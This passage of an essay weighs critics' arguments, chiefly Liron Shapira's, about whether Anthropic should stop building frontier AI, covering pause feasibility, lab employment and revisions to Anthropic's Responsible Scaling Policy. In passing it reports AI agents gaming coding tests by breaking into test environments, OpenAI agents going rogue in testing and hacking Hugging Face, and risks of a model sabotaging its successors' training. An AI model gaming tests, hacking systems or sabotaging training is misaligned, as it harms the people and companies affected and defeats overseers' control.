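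This result does not depend on the overall level of danger. Risks of 1% and 2% would give the same 6% threshold as 15% and 30%, because the careful lab would still halve the risk. A high P(doom) is therefore not enough to condemn Anthropic. Shapira also needs to show that its care makes little difference to the outcome, and his argument that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence would, if correct, strongly support that claim. The level of danger does matter if stopping has downsides, which this example ignores, and this is why Shapira and roon could agree about what to do at 1%.

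The example also leaves out Karnofsky's main hope, that rivals will copy the careful lab's safeguards. If copying cut their risk from 30% to 25%, the risk after entry would be 22% with no chance of a stop, so entry would be worthwhile even if it ruled one out. But entry might also bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time for an agreement. Nobody has measured how Anthropic's existence affects the chance of a stop, and its warnings might have raised that chance. Since the company entered years ago, leaving now would not necessarily undo any harm it has done.

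### Is a stop feasible?

Shapira's favourite evidence that governments can stop AI is the withdrawal of Claude Fable in June 2026, but he told Labenz and Prakash Narayanan that the motives were bad and that nobody had really considered China or a treaty. He called it a "clown show" because the administration's explanations changed from day to day while Anthropic insisted that the method for getting round Fable's safeguards was nothing special. Narayanan agreed that the technology industry had been deluded to think it was untouchable, but he worried that improvised regulation looked selective and almost vengeful.

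Elmore was happier about it. She told Shapira that many people had innocently believed nobody could stop a technology, and then the White House wanted to stop one and could. Shapira thought Fable probably did more good than harm, because it would help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. Elmore replied that people learn to turn around by practising now, not by promising to do it when the danger is great enough. Shapira came to agree that the practice was valuable, and compared it to refusing somebody another drink even though they might have driven home safely.

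The withdrawal is weaker evidence than either of them would like. The government kept customers from using one American company's finished model for less than a month, whereas a pause would have to keep many companies in several countries from training new models for years. In 2025 Miles told Shapira that he would press a magic button for a properly enforced treaty with a clear rule for ending it, but he feared that people would distort any big policy until it was useless or harmful. The Fable episode somewhat supports both that fear and Shapira's hope.

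The companies' position has shifted. In June, Labenz described Anthropic and OpenAI as at least open to some coordinated slowdown, though not the haphazard kind the administration had just imposed. Shapira welcomed this and wanted many more people to say the same, because he thinks a pause needs huge popular support.

If OpenAI is sincerely open to a slowdown, that weakens Karnofsky's view that rivals would simply celebrate if Anthropic slowed down. But being open to a slowdown does not commit either company to one, and it does not show what Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers would do.

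### Should worried people work there?

When Shapira questioned Miles's advice to consider safety jobs at frontier labs, Miles asked whether everyone who understood the danger should stay out of the room where people decide what happens. Shapira answered that he would rather lobby for the room not to exist. He conceded that sending some of them inside was better than nothing, but he would send most into government and public campaigning.

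Miles called this a false dichotomy. Most people can't get a job at these companies anyway, he said, so those who can might as well take one. He argued that if everybody sensible stays away, the culture inside gets much worse. He wanted recruits who would speak their minds at lunch and blow the whistle when necessary, even if they had to break non-disclosure agreements, and he suggested a fund to pay their legal costs.

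The events of September 2026 support Miles on this point. People took Coxon's warning seriously because he had trained models at both companies, and Hubinger and Marks could confirm it because they had stayed. But all three men had spent years at companies that were building the technology, and their candour did not stop the work. Miles's advice best suits people who would speak up.

Elmore would shame people who join the labs. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" after he published a long essay about his decision to work at Anthropic. She said he gave every reason not to join but joined anyway. She told Shapira that a future society might put AI developers on trial, much as the Allies tried Nazi officials at Nuremberg for acts that no law had defined as crimes at the time. She thought people who knowingly put others at such risk would deserve prison, though she might spare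 them in exchange for their cooperation. She said she wrote about the idea mainly to make employees think about leaving.

Shapira calls the companies "one of the biggest enemies" but would not go that far. He thinks campaigners should persuade lawmakers to ban the work and then punish anyone who breaks the law. He also objected to Elmore's habit of publicly guessing at people's motives. He said critics should give their opponents the benefit of the doubt, and she replied that the AI industry depends on the benefit of the doubt.

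Shapira suggested that people tempted by a job at Anthropic set conditions. He would feel guilty working there unless the company at least let him write on his profile that somebody should stop it. If enough sought-after recruits made such demands together, he thought, they might have leverage. Elmore doubted that the conditions would hold, because she thought Anthropic had already dropped earlier commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Even so, his proposal gives Miles's honest dissenters some bargaining power before they sign, while the company is still trying to recruit them.

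Shapira has joined protests outside AI companies' offices in San Francisco and has invited his listeners to find him at others. Elmore, who organised some of these protests, has since moved to Washington to focus on elected officials. She says polls show 60% to 80% support for PauseAI US's positions, depending on the question, and thinks the remaining task is to make politicians aware of that support.

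### Shapira's own use of AI

Shapira questions his own consistency. In *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban*, a live show from 25 March 2026, he said that Claude Code had made him 700% faster at his job, as though his company employed seven of him. He praised Anthropic's strategy and said it had "the mandate of heaven", then admitted that he was cheering on a "competition to hell". He told Wright that it was "almost hypocritical" to enjoy the tool and want to stop its makers, and compared himself to Homer Simpson accepting a doughnut from the devil. He defends himself by arguing that today's AI does much more good than harm, and that the danger lies in future AI.

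Shapira's subscription doesn't affect whether he is right about the labs, but his best excuse for it resembles theirs. He can say that the race would go on without his money, since Anthropic would hardly notice if he cancelled. Karnofsky told Wiblin that this reasoning fails in cases like littering, where the world would be better off if everyone who thought alike refrained. Shapira can reply that he is one of many customers, while Anthropic is one of a handful of companies whose choices might change the outcome. That seems a fair reason to hold the company to a stricter standard.

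Shapira's shares in AI companies are harder to excuse. Elmore thinks it is morally corrupting to have a financial stake in the bad future, although she sparingly uses chatbots. Buying Google shares from another investor gives Google no new money, but it means Shapira gains if the race continues. In 2025 he and Miles praised former OpenAI employees who had risked millions of dollars in stock to keep their right to speak. Shapira admitted that he gave up nothing by asking others to make the same sacrifice, but he asked them anyway.

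## Scaling commitments and the question of when to stop

Shapira thinks people should prepare to stop before stopping feels necessary. Anthropic seemed to have done this in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy described levels of ability at which a model would become more dangerous, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

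Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment lasted until early 2026.

The policy did affect what the company built. In May 2025, Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it activated ASL-3. Karnofsky, whose main job at Anthropic was the RSP, believes this led to stronger defences against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get forbidden answers from a model. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and he thinks a public goal made that help easier to get.

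Anthropic also kept adjusting the policy, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 the company decided that a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt would prompt more testing and preparation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

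Anthropic gave reasons for all of this, arguing, for example, that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. It also added some thresholds, including one for models that could greatly speed up AI research. But these three changes all made the policy easier to satisfy.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

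Version 3.0 ended the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this separation.

| Part of version 3.4 | What Anthropic undertakes to do | Whether it must delay AI development |
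|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months, show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year | No |
| Safety roadmap | Publish ambitious safety goals and grade its own progress | No; these are "not hard commitments" |
| Industry recommendations | Promote them by example, research and lobbying | No; Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone |
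| Commitments that depend on competitors | Meet a high standard of safety if it has a clear lead, or match its competitors if they all have strong safeguards | Yes, if necessary, in those two situations |

The capability thresholds remain, but mainly as part of the industry recommendations. They cover AI that helps people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, AI that can replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of these kinds, AI in a position to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and AI that automates the work of top research teams. At each threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should have to make a strong argument that its systems are safe. For automated research, the argument would have to cover theft by the most capable states, misuse by the developer's own chief executive, and models with dangerous goals.

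Anthropic's own plans are less demanding, and its promises are weakest for AI that can automate research, the kind that worries Shapira most. It expects to meet the industry standard for the simpler weapons threat and for sabotage, though it offers no guarantee. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects, extensive monitoring of its internal AI development and tests of Claude's behaviour, but says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

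The commitments that depend on competitors could still force a delay for models that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A single careless rival close behind would release Anthropic from both obligations, and its staff usually describe that situation when they explain why they keep building.

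Anthropic can still pause, and says it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models make the extra risk look small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. The company must also explain the comparison with its rivals and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements would make a decision to proceed more visible, but nobody outside the company could veto it.

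### Shapira's goalposts

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that much more significant action against AI risk may eventually be justified. This will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent concrete danger than we have today", and on knowing enough about the danger to write useful rules. Shapira read the passage aloud in his February episode and at first interpreted it charitably, saying it might mean that Amodei wasn't convinced yet and that evidence would convince him.

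Stewart wondered what evidence Amodei meant. AI agents had already got round faults in their coding tests in ways nobody had trained them to, sometimes by breaking into the test environment. Shapira then said that the essay should have listed what would turn Amodei into a doomer. He found the omission "pretty damning", because anybody with ten years in AI knows how easily developers pass a goalpost and then reinterpret it. He suspected that AI had already passed some of the goalposts Amodei might choose, or would very soon.

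Shapira cites Sam Altman as a precedent, saying that Altman once suggested it might be time to slow down when AIs began to surprise their makers with new capabilities, then tweeted a year or two later that he loved training the next GPT because it was a fun puzzle to see which capabilities came out. Shapira told this story from memory and gave no dates, so it is weak evidence of what Altman said. Even in Shapira's version, Altman said only that it might be time to slow down, which is hardly a promise. Surprise is also a poor test of danger, since a new capability can be both unexpected and harmless, such as skill at poetry. Still, the story shows how a loosely worded condition can be met without anyone feeling obliged to act on it.

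Stewart said that if the criteria for stopping are vague, people with a lot to lose can easily persuade themselves that the time hasn't come. The heads of AI companies, he said, would give up enormous wealth by stopping. He thought even very rational people in that position should commit to clear criteria in advance.

Neither man mentioned the RSP, and the episode came out almost three weeks before version 3.0. Applying their objection to the policy is therefore an inference from what they said about Amodei's essay.

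"No goalposts" is too strong a description of Anthropic. When Shapira called Altman's remark the one time that the head of an AI company had set a goalpost, Amodei could have pointed to thresholds that Anthropic had been publishing for more than two years, with a promise to halt if its safeguards weren't ready.

But crossing one of these thresholds meant only that Anthropic needed better safeguards, and once it had them it could carry on. The company never named a result that would make it give up on building more powerful models, or a level of evidence at which it would ask governments to stop everyone from building them.

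The phrase "responsible scaling" invites the same criticism, because it presupposes that scaling will continue. Someone who doubts that anyone can safely build superintelligence could agree with every threshold in the policy and still think that Anthropic had skipped the main question. Karnofsky's account of the policy's origins supports this reading. In 2023 he helped METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies. He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that he mainly wanted to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to try out practices that regulators might later require.

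But a promise to wait for safeguards becomes a promise to stop if nobody can build them, and Shapira believes nobody can build them for alignment. The old RSP might therefore have come closer to what he wants than its name suggests, but Anthropic gave up the general promise before it had to find out whether the safeguards could be built.

### The case for breaking the promise

Judging by Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0, that moment may have been close. When Anthropic adopted the new version, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its products so severely that the effect would be similar. He did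 not think Anthropic should do either unilaterally.

He also thinks the promise made the company's judgement worse. Everyone knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage Anthropic, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't crossed it or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

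This is awkward for Stewart, who recommends goalposts as a protection against motivated reasoning, because according to Karnofsky they gave people at Anthropic a new motive for it. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because the pressure came from letting the company judge its own compliance with its promise. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let someone else make that judgment. In its new policy, Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments, but for now its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision about its own.

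Karnofsky also argues that the evidence of danger can stay inconclusive for a long time. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high, but it couldn't show that the risk was low either. He expects AI to remain in this uncertain state for a long time, and thinks a company that paused alone during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade the world to act.

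Shapira similarly argues that stopping never feels right. He concludes that people should stop before the evidence is clear, whereas Karnofsky concludes that a company shouldn't promise to. If Karnofsky is right about the grey zone, Amodei's wait for stronger evidence could be very long and might end only when AI is already extremely dangerous. That makes it more important for Amodei to say what evidence he is waiting for.

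Critics focused more on whether Anthropic had kept its word than on whether the new policy was sensible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to the companion post, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if somebody else releases one first. Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and noted that he had called it empty. One reader, willing to give him credit, asked where he had said so in advance.

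Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that many people still got the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Anthropic encourages that impression in version 3.4, where it says the old policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The right to amend the policy makes the change legitimate under Anthropic's rules, but is little help to people who trusted the company because of the old promise.

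The same right applies to the rest. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but does not have to give earlier notice.

Anthropic revised version 3 four times by July. The July revision clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic will consider crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The company specified that the second test is met only if the pace actually rises, so steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and argues that a steady trend is likely to continue. That is reasonable,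 but it means AI could do a very large share of the company's research before either test is met. Shapira might call this moving the goalposts, though Anthropic published the change and explained its reasons.

### Slowing down in practice

By September 2026, Altman was talking about slowing down again. He told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026) that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that he expected companies like OpenAI to have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently gone rogue during testing and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Shapira had complained that Altman ignored his own warning sign. This time Altman did respond to one, but only after a real break-in, and he was talking about slowing the release of models rather than their training.

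A model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. Anthropic warns in its policy that sabotage risks are likely to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed. Anthropic can keep using the model and training the next one unless one of the commitments about competitors applies.
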